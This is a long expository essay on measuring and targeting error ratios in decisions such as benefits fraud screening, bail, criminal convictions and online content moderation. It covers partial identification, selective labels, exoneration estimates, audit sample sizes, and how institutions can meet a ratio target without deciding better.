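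Researchers have often made the manager's assumption. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu observe in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022) that doctors, judges and teachers make systematically different decisions about similar cases, and that standard methods attribute all such differences to preferences. Their own method, which they apply to radiologists, also allows for differences in skill.

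The method relies on something close to random assignment, which gives each radiologist a similar mix of patients. Two radiologists who differ only in their thresholds are on the same ROC curve, so the one who diagnoses more patients should miss fewer cases. In the example, the less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients and also misses more cases, which a difference in thresholds alone could not explain.

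The evidence is not always so clear. If the radiologist who diagnosed more patients had missed slightly fewer cases, the cause could be a lower threshold, poorer skill or both. Chan and colleagues therefore claim only that the data can *partially* identify skill and preferences, which means narrowing the range of possible values without fixing them exactly. Even this requires both error rates or equivalent information, and nobody can recover the two rates from the error ratio alone.

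### Every way of meeting the target

A decision-maker meets a target of $r$ whenever its misses equal $r$ times its false alarms. The number of misses is the miss rate, $1-D$, times the number of fraudulent claims. The number of false alarms is $F$ times the number of honest ones. Therefore

$$1-D = r \cdot \frac{\text{honest claims}}{\text{fraudulent claims}} \cdot F.$$

In the benefits office, with four honest claims for each fraudulent one, a target of 10 means the miss rate must be 40 times the false-alarm rate. On the ROC graph, this is a straight line that starts in the top left corner, where the office makes no errors. It passes through the point with 50 misses and 5 false alarms, then setting C, with 100 misses and 10 false alarms. It reaches the bottom edge at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, where the office misses all 200 frauds and flags 20 honest claims.

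At that last point the office only harasses honest people, yet it still meets the target. At $c = 5$ its errors cost 300 units, 100 more than if it closed and paid every claim.

Suppose the office is at C and buys better software, which catches another 50 frauds without flagging any more honest claims. The errors fall from (100, 10) to (50, 10), and their cost falls from 150 units to 100. But the error ratio falls to 5, so the office is off target. If the software had halved the false alarms instead, the ratio would have risen to 20, which is off target in the other direction. An improvement keeps the office on target only if it reduces both errors in the same proportion.

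Aiming for a target ratio can also lead to choosing a bad rule over a lottery. Smith's thesis, *Conditions under which random acquittal is better than acquitting the guilty*, compares two ways of protecting innocent defendants: adopting rules that reduce wrongful convictions but increase wrongful acquittals, and acquitting some defendants at random. Smith proves that under certain conditions the rules do worse than random acquittal by every quantitative measure, including the number of innocent people convicted.

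For example, suppose the office is at setting B, where it flags 140 frauds and 40 honest claims. A new rule then bars it from using some of its best evidence, and it flags only 40 frauds and 20 honest claims. If it had kept the evidence and dropped 55% of its flags by lottery, it would have flagged 63 frauds and 18 honest claims. The lottery is better because it catches more frauds and flags fewer honest claims. But the error ratio is 8 under the rule and 7.6 under the lottery, so an inspector who wanted a ratio of 10 would prefer the rule because its ratio is closer.

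The claims flagged at B include 3.5 frauds for each honest claim, so the lottery lets through 3.5 frauds for each honest claimant it spares. A protective rule that lets through more than that is worse than chance, and the rule here let through five. Smith also derives an upper bound on Blackstone's ratio, under one conception of it, and the example suggests why a bound should exist. If 95% of convicted defendants are guilty, releasing them at random frees 19 guilty people for each innocent one, and no careful rule should free more.

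Smith challenges supporters of any protective rule to show that it does not meet the damaging conditions. A higher threshold easily meets this challenge in this example because it drops the weakest cases first. The challenge is more serious for rules that keep good evidence from the jury.

### The ratio as a constraint

A defender of error ratios could reply that nobody should use one alone. The office could choose the setting with the fewest total errors among those where $r$ is at least 10. This excludes the office that catches nothing, because it makes 220 errors and C makes 110. It also excludes B, which makes only 100 errors but has a ratio of 1.5. The office then accepts more errors overall in order to flag fewer honest people, as Blackstone's followers want.

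With the better software, the office misses 50 frauds and flags 10 honest claims, but its ratio of 5 violates the constraint. Unless it can find another setting that complies, it has to go back to C and miss 50 more frauds. Going back protects nobody, because C also flags 10 honest claims. A constraint meant to protect honest claimants should not rule out an outcome that is no worse for them and better for everyone else.

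The constraint also makes an honest person's protection depend on how many other people cheat. If the number of frauds fell from 200 to 100 and the office stayed at C, it would miss 50 of them, and $r$ would fall to 5. The office would then violate the constraint, although honest claimants faced the same 1.25% risk as before. If the number of frauds rose to 400, $r$ would be 20, and the office could flag twice as many honest claims before it reached the limit.

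Epps's looser instruction to minimise false convictions, repeated in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, avoids these problems because it contains no number. DeKay's argument does not apply to it, because a higher standard of proof does shift the balance of errors in the intended direction when the cases stay the same. But the instruction has no stopping point, so a court could follow it by convicting nobody.

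Cullerne Bown tests such principles by asking which of two policies is better when we know every outcome.

| | Guilty convicted | Guilty acquitted | Innocent acquitted | Innocent convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 560 | 1,300 | 7,913 | 385 |
| Policy Y | 288 | 1,572 | 8,197 | 101 |

Cullerne Bown says we don't know whether X or Y is better, because the law has no rule for ranking them, and proposes borrowing one from research on search engines. A target error ratio of ten doesn't help, since the ratio is 3.4 under X and 15.6 under Y. But we can rank them with a cost ratio. Y convicts 284 fewer innocent people than X and acquits 272 more guilty ones, so it is better if a wrongful conviction is at least as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

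Cullerne Bown objects that this approach includes only the two errors, not the correct verdicts. Leaving them out is harmless here because both policies apply to the same 1,860 guilty and 8,298 innocent people, and the cost ratio already measures each error against the correct verdict.

### Capping one error rate

Someone who wants a firm limit on harm to honest people can cap the false-alarm rate directly, then catch as many frauds as the cap allows. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best way to do this is to flag the claims with the highest likelihood ratios until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. A cost ratio also leads to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, so the two approaches differ only in where they set the cut-off.

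The table compares a cap of 2%, or 16 of the 800 honest claims, with an error ratio of exactly 10.

| Outcome | Misses | False alarms | Cost at $c = 5$ | Error ratio of 10? | Within the 2% cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting C | 100 | 10 | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Software that catches more fraud | 50 | 10 | 100 | No (5) | Yes |
| Software that flags fewer honest claims | 100 | 5 | 125 | No (20) | Yes |
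| Flagging 20 honest claims and no frauds | 200 | 20 | 300 | Yes | No |
| Flagging nobody | 200 | 0 | 200 | Undefined | Yes |

The cap allows both improvements and rules out the office that only harasses honest people. It also allows flagging nobody, so the office needs the second instruction, to catch as many frauds as it can.

The drawback is that the office has a reason to flag as many honest claims as the cap allows. At setting C it flags 10, and the cap allows 16. By sending 20% of claims to setting B, it can catch eight more frauds and flag six more honest claims. The rule requires this, but at $c = 5$ it raises the cost of errors from 150 units to 172. The cap assigns no cost to flagging the sixteenth honest claimant and an unlimited cost to flagging the seventeenth, and few people would defend either valuation.

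The two approaches also respond differently to a rise in fraud. When there are 800 fraudulent claims and 800 honest ones, an office with $c = 5$ should move to B, and each honest claimant's risk rises from 1.25% to 5%. Under the cap, that risk stays at or below 2%. The cap therefore suits someone who thinks the state owes each honest person a fixed limit on the risk of a false accusation, whatever other people do. Someone who cares about total harm has less reason to favor it, because the number of people harmed still grows with the number of claims. At 2%, an office with eight million honest claimants could wrongly flag 160,000 of them.

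## Which errors get counted

An inspector has to find the benefits office's errors before checking its error ratio. At setting C the office misses 100 frauds and flags 10 honest claims, but the inspector doesn't have these numbers. The inspector learns of a wrongful flag when the claimant appeals and wins, and of a missed fraud when an auditor happens to examine the claim.

Suppose a system makes 10 wrongful flags and misses 100 frauds, so the true ratio of missed frauds to wrongful flags is 10. If appeals reveal 60% of the wrongful flags and audits reveal 10% of the missed frauds, the inspector sees 6 wrongful flags and 10 missed frauds. The **measured error ratio**, which counts only discovered errors, is 10/6, or about 1.7.

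Now suppose the office shortens the deadline for appeals, and only 20% of the wrongful flags are discovered. The measured ratio rises to 10/2, or 5. The office still flags the same people, but the inspector would conclude that it had become more careful about flagging honest ones. Honest claimants are worse off, because fewer of them can get a wrongful flag reversed.

If $s_N$ is the share of false negatives that come to light and $s_P$ the share of false positives, then

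$$r_{\text{measured}} = r \cdot \frac{s_N}{s_P}.$$

To recover $r$, the inspector would have to divide out the two shares, but working out either share requires the total number of errors, which the inspector was trying to find. An office could exploit this, but the measured ratio can mislead even when everybody is honest. If the auditors get twice the budget and find twice as many missed frauds, the measured ratio doubles.

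### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Some errors stay hidden because the decision prevents anyone from finding out what would have happened otherwise. This is the **selective labels problem**, in which the outcome is visible only for cases decided one way.

The standard example is bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York, the law tells judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. A false negative is releasing someone who then fails to appear, which the court can count. A false positive is jailing someone who would have appeared, which nobody can count because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date.

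Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied these decisions in New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). In the 2017 working-paper version, they report that judges released 73.6% of defendants, and that 11.3% of all defendants were released and then failed to appear. The 26.4% who were not released went to jail. If all of those jailed would have appeared, the error ratio was 11.3/26.4, or 0.43. If only a few would have appeared, it was far higher. The court's records are consistent with any ratio from 0.43 upwards.

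In the benefits office, by contrast, the hidden errors are the dishonest claims it doesn't flag. The office investigates the claims it flags, so it can find out which were honest, but it pays the rest and usually learns nothing more about them.

Alexander D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. The company knew whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that unpaid loans, which the lender can see, mostly hurt the lender, while refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant. A lender that judged its loan officers only by the errors it could see would therefore push them to refuse more people.

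### Using lenient judges to check strict ones

Kleinberg and colleagues wanted to know whether an algorithm could choose whom to jail better than judges do. They trained one on data from released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, and then had to compare it with the judges without knowing whether jailed defendants would have appeared if released.

Their solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. Compared with that group, the release rate was 6.6 percentage points lower for the next fifth and 22.3 points lower for the strictest fifth.

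The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were all known. They then simulated jailing more of these people, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest, until the jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. Because they never simulated releasing anyone whom a judge had jailed, they didn't have to guess at missing outcomes.

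The second-most-lenient judges jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants compared with the most lenient, and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. Kleinberg and colleagues calculate that the algorithm could have achieved a 20.1% reduction by jailing the same number of additional people, or matched the judges' reduction by jailing an additional 2.8% of all defendants.

The comparison assumes that cases reach judges more or less at random, and that among defendants whom the algorithm rates as equally risky, those released by lenient judges are no safer on average than those released by strict ones. The second assumption could be false because judges rely on much more information than algorithms have, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) stress in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*. If the lenient judges were unusually good at using that information, the algorithm would get credit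 for their skill. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants released by lenient judges and used it to predict the outcomes for those released by stricter judges. The predictions were about right, which suggests that the lenient judges had no special skill.

A more ambitious simulation let the algorithm make every decision, including releasing people whom judges had jailed. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. This time they had to fill in the missing outcomes, so they assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. In their example of how this could go wrong, judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, but the data don't record tattoos,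 so the algorithm treats these defendants as no riskier than the young people whom judges released.

They therefore tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The estimated reduction in failures to appear was still 58% as large as before, and the estimated reduction in jailing was 44% as large.

These results also narrow the range for the error ratio, though Kleinberg and colleagues do not use them this way. In the main simulation, the jailing rate falls from 26.4% to 15.4% with no increase in failures to appear, so the judges must have jailed at least 11% of all defendants unnecessarily. The ratio was therefore at most 11.3/11, or about 1. Under the pessimistic assumption, the avoidable share is about 4.9%, and the ratio could be as high as 2.3. A range of 0.43 to 2.3 is much better than one with no upper limit, but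 it would still be of little use to an overseer checking whether the judges had met a target of 1.

### Comparing two systems without knowing either error rate

An experiment can avoid the need for lenient judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to require a cash deposit before releasing someone. In a random selection of cases, the judge received a recommendation based on a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The researchers tested whether the recommendations led to fewer errors.

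Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, with these invented results:

| | Released without a deposit | Released and reoffended | Released and did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| Judge with recommendation | 720 | 105 | 615 |

We don't know how many defendants in either group would have stayed out of trouble if released, but the number should be about the same in both because the groups were chosen at random. If it is 800, the judges working alone made 200 false positives and those with the recommendation made 185. If it is 900, the figures are 300 and 285. In either case, the recommendation prevented 15 false positives and added 5 false negatives, which is worthwhile whenever $c$ is above one third.

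An overseer with a cost ratio can say which of two systems is better, even though nobody can calculate the error ratio of either. This is another advantage of treating Blackstone's number as an exchange rate, because the comparison requires only the difference between the two systems in the number of errors of each kind.

In the real experiment, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that following the score automatically would have produced more false positives than the judges did. They could only put limits on the size of that difference, because the score sometimes favoured releasing someone the judge had required to pay a deposit, as it did in 89 of the 943 cases where the judge worked alone. The method also assumes that defendants don't know whether the judge saw a recommendation, since knowing might affect their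 behaviour.

### Wrongful convictions

The passage of time doesn't necessarily reveal whether a criminal verdict was right. Courts find out whether a released defendant appears, but a convicted one may protest innocence for decades without anybody investigating. The main evidence of wrongful convictions comes from exonerations, in which the authorities clear someone after new evidence of innocence emerges. Exonerations depend on lawyers, surviving evidence and luck.

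In *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014), Samuel Gross and colleagues studied death sentences because these receive far more scrutiny than other convictions, so a larger share of the errors should come to light. Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death in the United States from 1973 to 2004, 117, or 1.6%, had been exonerated by the end of 2004.

This figure is too low, partly because there had been little time to find errors in recent cases, and partly because many other prisoners had left death row for a life sentence, after which few people keep looking for evidence of their innocence. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who drop out of a study. Suppose 1,000 people are sentenced to death, 20 are exonerated in the first decade, and 490 then leave death row for other reasons. Of the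 490 who remain, 10 are exonerated in the second decade. The simple exoneration rate is 3%. But the chance of exoneration was 2% in the first decade and about 2% in the second for those still there, so a person who stayed on death row for both decades would have had a 4% chance.

With the real data, the estimated chance of exoneration after 21 years under threat of execution was 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%). If that rate applies to everyone in the data, about 307 were innocent, and the legal system had identified only 38% of them by the end of 2004.

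The estimate assumes that people who left death row would have been exonerated as often as those who stayed. Gross and colleagues think it is more likely too low than too high, partly because courts can replace a death sentence with a lesser one when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, and because some innocent prisoners would never be exonerated however long they waited. Some exonerations can also be mistaken, which would inflate the estimate. The estimate seems reasonable for death sentences, but we can't apply it to burglary or shoplifting, where the evidence, the trials and the proportion of guilty pleas are different.

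The delay also distorts comparisons between years. Last year's convictions will have produced almost no exonerations yet, so a court will always seem to have become more accurate recently.

### What an acquittal proves

To calculate a court's error ratio, we would also need to know how many of the people it acquitted were guilty. We can infer very little about this from an acquittal. Laudan (2010), in *Need verdicts come in pairs?*, explains that if the standard of proof is 95%, an acquittal means only that the jury put the probability of guilt below 95%. The jury might have been convinced that the defendant was innocent or thought guilt highly likely. The US Supreme Court likewise held in 1984 that an acquittal proves only that there was a reasonable doubt.

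Of the two hypothetical courts in the previous section, the one with good evidence acquitted people who were 20% likely to be guilty, and the one with poor evidence acquitted people who were 83% likely to be guilty. The public record would list all of these cases as "not guilty". An inspector who counted every acquittal as correct would conclude that neither court had freed a guilty person, and one who counted every acquittal as a failure would be wrong about most of those by the court with good evidence.

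Laudan suggests that jurors, who have often formed a view about whether the defendant did it, could report that view as well as whether the evidence met the standard. Laudan wants to help innocent defendants clear their names and to warn the public about the probably guilty ones, but the same information would also help to count errors. If jurors reported that each of 500 acquitted defendants was 83% likely to be guilty, we could estimate that 415 of them were guilty without knowing which ones. This method works only if the jurors' probabilities are calibrated, and we would need to know who was really guilty to check that.

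### Error rates that online platforms publish

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, the European Commission requires online platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms remove posts that break the law or their own rules, and they now do much of this automatically. A false positive is an acceptable post that gets removed, and a false negative is a prohibited post that stays up.

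TikTok released its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February 2026, as Social Media Today noted. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU, and automated systems dealt with 93.8% of the violating content before any person had reviewed it. By TikTok's count, 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed to be accurate. If the other 2.4% were all wrongful removals, they numbered about 2.5 million in six months.

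For the first half of 2025, TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy of 99.2% and about 27.8 million removals. The error rate therefore seems to have tripled, from 0.8% to 2.4%, but the later total included comments for the first time, so TikTok may simply have been counting different things. The total then fell slightly, to about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, of which 94.1% were automated (Shopifreaks, 2026). At that volume, one percentage point of error means about a million removals every six months.

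Other ways of counting give very different results:

| Decisions covered | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok, EU, first half of 2025 | Removals outside the announced accuracy rate | 0.8% |
| TikTok, EU, second half of 2025 | Automated decisions not confirmed as accurate | 2.4% |
| TikTok, worldwide, October to December 2025 | Removed videos that TikTok later reinstated | 4.8% |
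| Several platforms, disputes taken to independent bodies | Resolved disputes in which the body overturned the platform | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, November 2024 to August 2025 | Decisions against the platform, including defaults | Over 75% |

The worldwide rate comes from the 175.3 million removals and 8.36 million reinstatements in Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The 52% is from eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* and covers more than 1,800 cases that independent bodies reviewed. It is so much higher than TikTok's own figures largely because people take only certain disputes to those bodies. The last row comes from one such body, which also ruled for the user when a platform failed to send it the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.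 Those rulings may well be fair, but they don't show that the platform's original decision was wrong.

The meaning of TikTok's 97.6% depends on how TikTok confirms a decision. If reviewers recheck a random sample, 2.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often they disagree with the software. If TikTok treats a removal as correct unless the user successfully appeals, the true error rate could be much higher. For example, if only a fifth of wrongful removals led to a successful appeal, the true error rate would be 12%.

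Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute criticizes the whole scheme in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. He calls the accuracy figures published so far essentially meaningless and shows how little can be learned from appeals. In late 2024, Meta's removals and other actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was making more mistakes, but it doesn't show how many, because some people never appeal and some groups are more willing to appeal than others.

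Davy wants platforms to publish precision (the share of removed posts that broke the rules) and recall (another name for the detection rate). An accuracy rate for removals, even if perfectly measured, gives only precision. A platform whose removals are 97.6% correct could still miss most of the harmful posts, or hardly any. Nobody can calculate its error ratio without an estimate of the misses. The European Commission notes that a new common template makes it easy to compare the *volume* of decisions across platforms, but volume does not measure either error.

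The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversed decisions as evidence that users can exercise their rights. This is a fair reading, since a reversal helps the person who appealed. But a platform that made appeals difficult would have fewer reversals and would look more accurate, like the benefits office at the beginning of this section.

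### Random audits

The most direct solution is to pick cases at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and check whether the decisions were right. Davy notes that platforms can do this because they can see everything users post. An independent reviewer would need a sample of both the posts the platform removed and the posts it left up.

Rare errors require large samples. If the true error rate is $p$, the number of cases needed to estimate it to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, is approximately

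$$n = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

| True error rate | Range the audit should give | Cases to audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% to 12% | 860 |
| 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.08% to 0.12% | 96,000 |

The auditor has to find roughly 90 errors in each case, which takes longer when errors are rarer. Even if an auditor checks 300 decisions and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

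An error ratio is harder to estimate than a single rate because both counts are uncertain. Suppose a larger benefits office handles 100,000 claims at setting C, and misses 10,000 frauds and flags 1,000 honest claims. If auditors investigate 1,000 claims chosen at random from all the claims, they will find about 100 missed frauds but only about 10 wrongful flags. Their estimate of the ratio will typically have a 95% range of about 5 to 19. Investigating 500 flagged claims and 500 paid ones instead narrows the range to about 7 to 14. An inspector still could not tell whether the office had moved from a ratio of 8 to a ratio of 12.

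These audits can also be harmful. About 444 of the 500 paid claims would be honest. The office earlier put the total cost of investigating an honest claimant at £3,000, mostly because of hardship, so investigating them all would cost about £1.3 million. The auditors could reduce the hardship by checking records without stopping payments, but they would then miss some of the frauds. A random audit of bail decisions would mean releasing defendants whom judges considered too risky, and few judges would agree to that.

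Finally, auditors make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 0.5% of a platform's removals are wrong, and its auditors mistake 1% of the correct removals for errors. If they also catch nearly all the real errors, they will report an error rate of about 1.5%, three times the true figure. A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. To correct it, the auditors would need a second reviewer to check the cases they marked as errors.

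## How a decision-maker can meet the target without deciding better

Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to miss ten frauds for each honest claim it flags, and makes the office's budget depend on reaching that ratio. The office is at setting B, where it misses 60 frauds and flags 40 honest claims, so its error ratio is 1.5. It could reach 10 by moving to setting C, but it would then catch 100 frauds instead of 140, and its managers like to announce how much fraud they catch.

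Instead of deciding better, a decision-maker can meet the target by adding errors of whichever kind hurts them less, choosing which cases to decide, relabeling the outcomes, or making errors harder to discover.

### Adding errors

The office can raise its ratio by paying claims that it knows are fraudulent. This isn't enough at setting B, because even if the office paid all 200 fraudulent claims and still flagged 40 honest ones, the ratio would be only 5. It works better for an office that is already close to the target. If the software misses 50 frauds and flags 10 honest claims, the office could pay another 50 fraudulent claims that it had caught, which would raise the ratio from 5 to 10.

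An office whose ratio is too high can do the opposite. Suppose it misses 100 frauds and flags 5 honest claims, a ratio of 20. If it caught 50 more frauds, the ratio would fall to 10 and the cost of its errors at $c = 5$ would fall from 125 to 75. If it instead flagged 5 more honest claims, the ratio would also fall to 10, but the cost would rise to 150. Catching 50 more frauds takes months of investigation, while flagging 5 more people takes a few minutes. Both results are on the line of equal error ratio, so a minister who looks only at the ratio cannot tell them apart.

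### An officer with a bonus for cleared cases

Incentives can also add errors that nobody intends. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice*, Adamson and Rentschler model a police officer who divides a fixed budget between patrol and investigation. Each civilian either works or steals from a neighbour. Thieves choose their targets at random and the officer patrols at random, because the other side could exploit any pattern. A patrol in the right place stops the theft, but the officer still has to identify the thief. Spending more on investigation makes it more likely that the culprit is punished rather than somebody else.

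The officer earns a bonus whenever a case ends in a punishment, even if the wrong person is punished. If a later review finds that the person was innocent, the officer receives a penalty. The expected penalty for a wrongful punishment is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of a review. When the bonus is large compared with this expected penalty, the officer patrols more and investigates less, because punishing almost any suspect earns the bonus.

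A civilian steals if honest work would pay less than

$$y^* = S - \alpha\,(S + q\psi),$$

where $S$ is the amount a successful thief takes, $\alpha$ is the chance that a patrol interrupts the theft, $q$ is the chance that the investigation then punishes the culprit, and $\psi$ is the fine. More patrol raises $\alpha$, but it leaves less money for investigation and so lowers $q$. Crime is therefore lowest when the officer does some of each.

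Adamson and Rentschler illustrate this with 1,001 civilians, thefts of 8,000 and a fine of 160,000. If incomes average 18,000, as in one of their two income distributions, their formulas give roughly these results:

| Bonus ÷ reprimand | Budget spent on patrol | Clearance rate | Thieves | Thieves who go unpunished | Honest workers punished | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 19% | 95 | 91 | 13.7 | 6.6 |
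| 1.05 | 58% | 22% | 89 | 85 | 15.4 | 5.5 |
| 1.25 | 91% | 34% | 182 | 169 | 49.3 | 3.4 |

The clearance rate is the number of punishments, including punishments of the wrong person, divided by the number of thieves. Crime is lowest when the bonus is 1.05 times the reprimand. When the bonus is 1.25 times the reprimand, the clearance rate is 50% higher, but there are twice as many thieves and three times as many false convictions. The ratio of unpunished thieves to false convictions falls from 5.5 to 3.4.

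A minister who thought that 5.5 was too lenient would see both the ratio and the clearance rate improving. Adamson and Rentschler describe such cases as ones where both measures improve while the police do worse. This assumes that somebody wants a lower ratio. A follower of Blackstone would correctly treat the fall in this example as a warning.

Adamson and Rentschler prove that in their theoretical model, clearance rates and crime always rise together once the bonus is above the crime-minimising level, and that false convictions are already rising at that level. Their only evidence that the error ratio can fall at the same time is a numerical example, which assumes very poor detective work. Even when crime is lowest, only 13% of investigations end with the actual culprit punished, and this falls to 3% in the last row.

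The result depends on the fixed budget, on a bonus that the officer keeps unless somebody reviews the case, on thieves who respond to the chance of punishment, and on weak cases leading to punishment. The model allows for a minimum standard of evidence, but Adamson and Rentschler set it to zero in this example. If a court threw out most weak cases, the officer would gain much less from careless investigation.

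### Choosing which cases to decide

The benefits office could reach the target ratio of 10 without judging any claim differently. At setting B it flags 70 claims, 40 fraudulent and 30 honest, that it would not flag at C. If it transfers these to another agency, its own record will have 60 missed frauds and 10 wrongful flags, a ratio of 6. If it then takes over a small scheme with 40 petty frauds and pays them all without checking, its missed frauds rise to 100 and its ratio to 10. The other agency may still flag all 30 honest claimants.

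Prosecutors have a similar choice. In *Social Trust in Criminal Justice*, Kleinfeld and Dancig-Rosenberg (2022) point out that conviction rates include only the cases prosecutors decided to bring, which rewards prosecutors for picking easy cases over serious ones. They cite an average rate of 94.5%, but we can't tell how much of that is due to skill and how much to selection.

The best evidence on selection comes from heart surgery. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass operations in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the state's records contain, and can lower a published rate by turning away patients who are sicker than those records indicate.

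Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, tested for this with the records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared the change in how ill patients were in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, measuring illness by patients' hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. They did this both for patients who had bypass surgery, whom surgeons can select, and for everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whom surgeons cannot select.

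After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients showed no such decline in illness. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and healthier patients accounted for the whole increase.

The report cards seemed to be working for bypass patients, whose one-year death rate fell by about one percentage point. But among heart attack patients who had already been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point, from 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Refusing surgery to somebody who would have benefited is a false negative, which the published death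 rates did not include.

The blog Healthcare Economist, in *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), cautions that patients were also choosing their surgeons, which makes it hard to isolate selection by surgeons. But patients switching surgeons within a state would not have made the state's bypass patients healthier overall. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. One benefit of the report cards was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. The study by Dranove and colleagues covers at most the first four years, and they say the long-run effects could be better.

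### Relabelling the outcomes

The office can also stay at setting B and record 34 of its 40 wrongful flags as "advisory letters". It then reports 60 missed frauds and 6 wrongful flags, a ratio of 10 to 1. If an advisory letter stops a payment just as a flag does, the 34 claimants are no better off.

In 2014, a newspaper investigation found that police in Los Angeles had classified nearly 1,200 violent crimes as minor offences in a single year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD watchdog to launch broad inquiry into misclassified crime stats* (2014), correct recording would have raised the official number of aggravated assaults by almost 14%. The target was the number of serious crimes, not an error ratio, but in both cases only the category of an event changes, not the event itself.

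The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found a larger problem in its *Review of Crime Classification Practices* (2015). From a sample of 3,856 reports of lesser crimes from 2008 to 2014, it concluded that about 9% of the "simple" assaults each year should have been classified as aggravated. Because simple assaults are much more common, reclassifying them would have raised each year's count of aggravated assaults by 36% on average. The review did not look for errors in the other direction. A police audit found that about 6% of the aggravated assaults recorded in 2014 should have been simple ones, so the net undercount was somewhat smaller.

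The motive is less clear. WitnessLA's *LAPD Misreports 1200 Violent Crimes as Minor Crimes, Says LA Times Investigation* reports that some officers blamed pressure from above to meet crime-reduction targets, while the police chief blamed human error. The inspector general attributed the errors to poor procedures, widespread misconceptions and, in a few cases, mistakes by individual officers. The FBI's written guidance was inconsistent and left it unclear how to classify a strangling. Such ambiguous categories make relabelling easy, because an officer under pressure can choose the milder label each time without recording anything plainly false.

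A more recent case in Washington, D.C., has stronger evidence of intent. The Washington Times (2026) describes an internal police report that found senior officers had reclassified hundreds of crimes as lesser offences. In the report, several police leaders blamed a "culture of fear" under the chief. Federal prosecutors brought no charges, but 13 officials faced possible dismissal. The city's inspector general later found a "systemic breakdown" of controls over the data from 2015 to 2025 but did not report any fraud, according to AP's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026). The lack of a fraud finding doesn't clear anyone, because the inspectors examined the department's controls instead of individual crime reports, according to The Washington Informer.

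### Making errors harder to discover

If the minister counts only the errors that are discovered, the office doesn't need to relabel anything. Suppose auditors find 30 of the 60 missed frauds. The measured error ratio will be 10 if only 3 of the 40 wrongly flagged claimants win an appeal. The office can reduce appeals by shortening the deadline, demanding original documents, or not telling people why it flagged them.

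The office also gains by helping the auditors find the frauds it missed. If they find all 60, the office can lose six appeals instead of three and still meet its target. An office with a high target therefore has a reason to be very open about the frauds it missed and to obstruct anyone who says it flagged them wrongly. People could easily mistake its openness about fraud for general honesty.

Hiding errors can also lead to more of them. In Adamson and Rentschler's model, the officer's expected reprimand depends on the chance that somebody reviews the case. If that chance falls from 50% to 42%, the expected reprimand falls by 16%, enough to move the officer from the middle row of the table to the last. False convictions then triple, and reviewers find a smaller share of them.

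### Models that exploit their scoring

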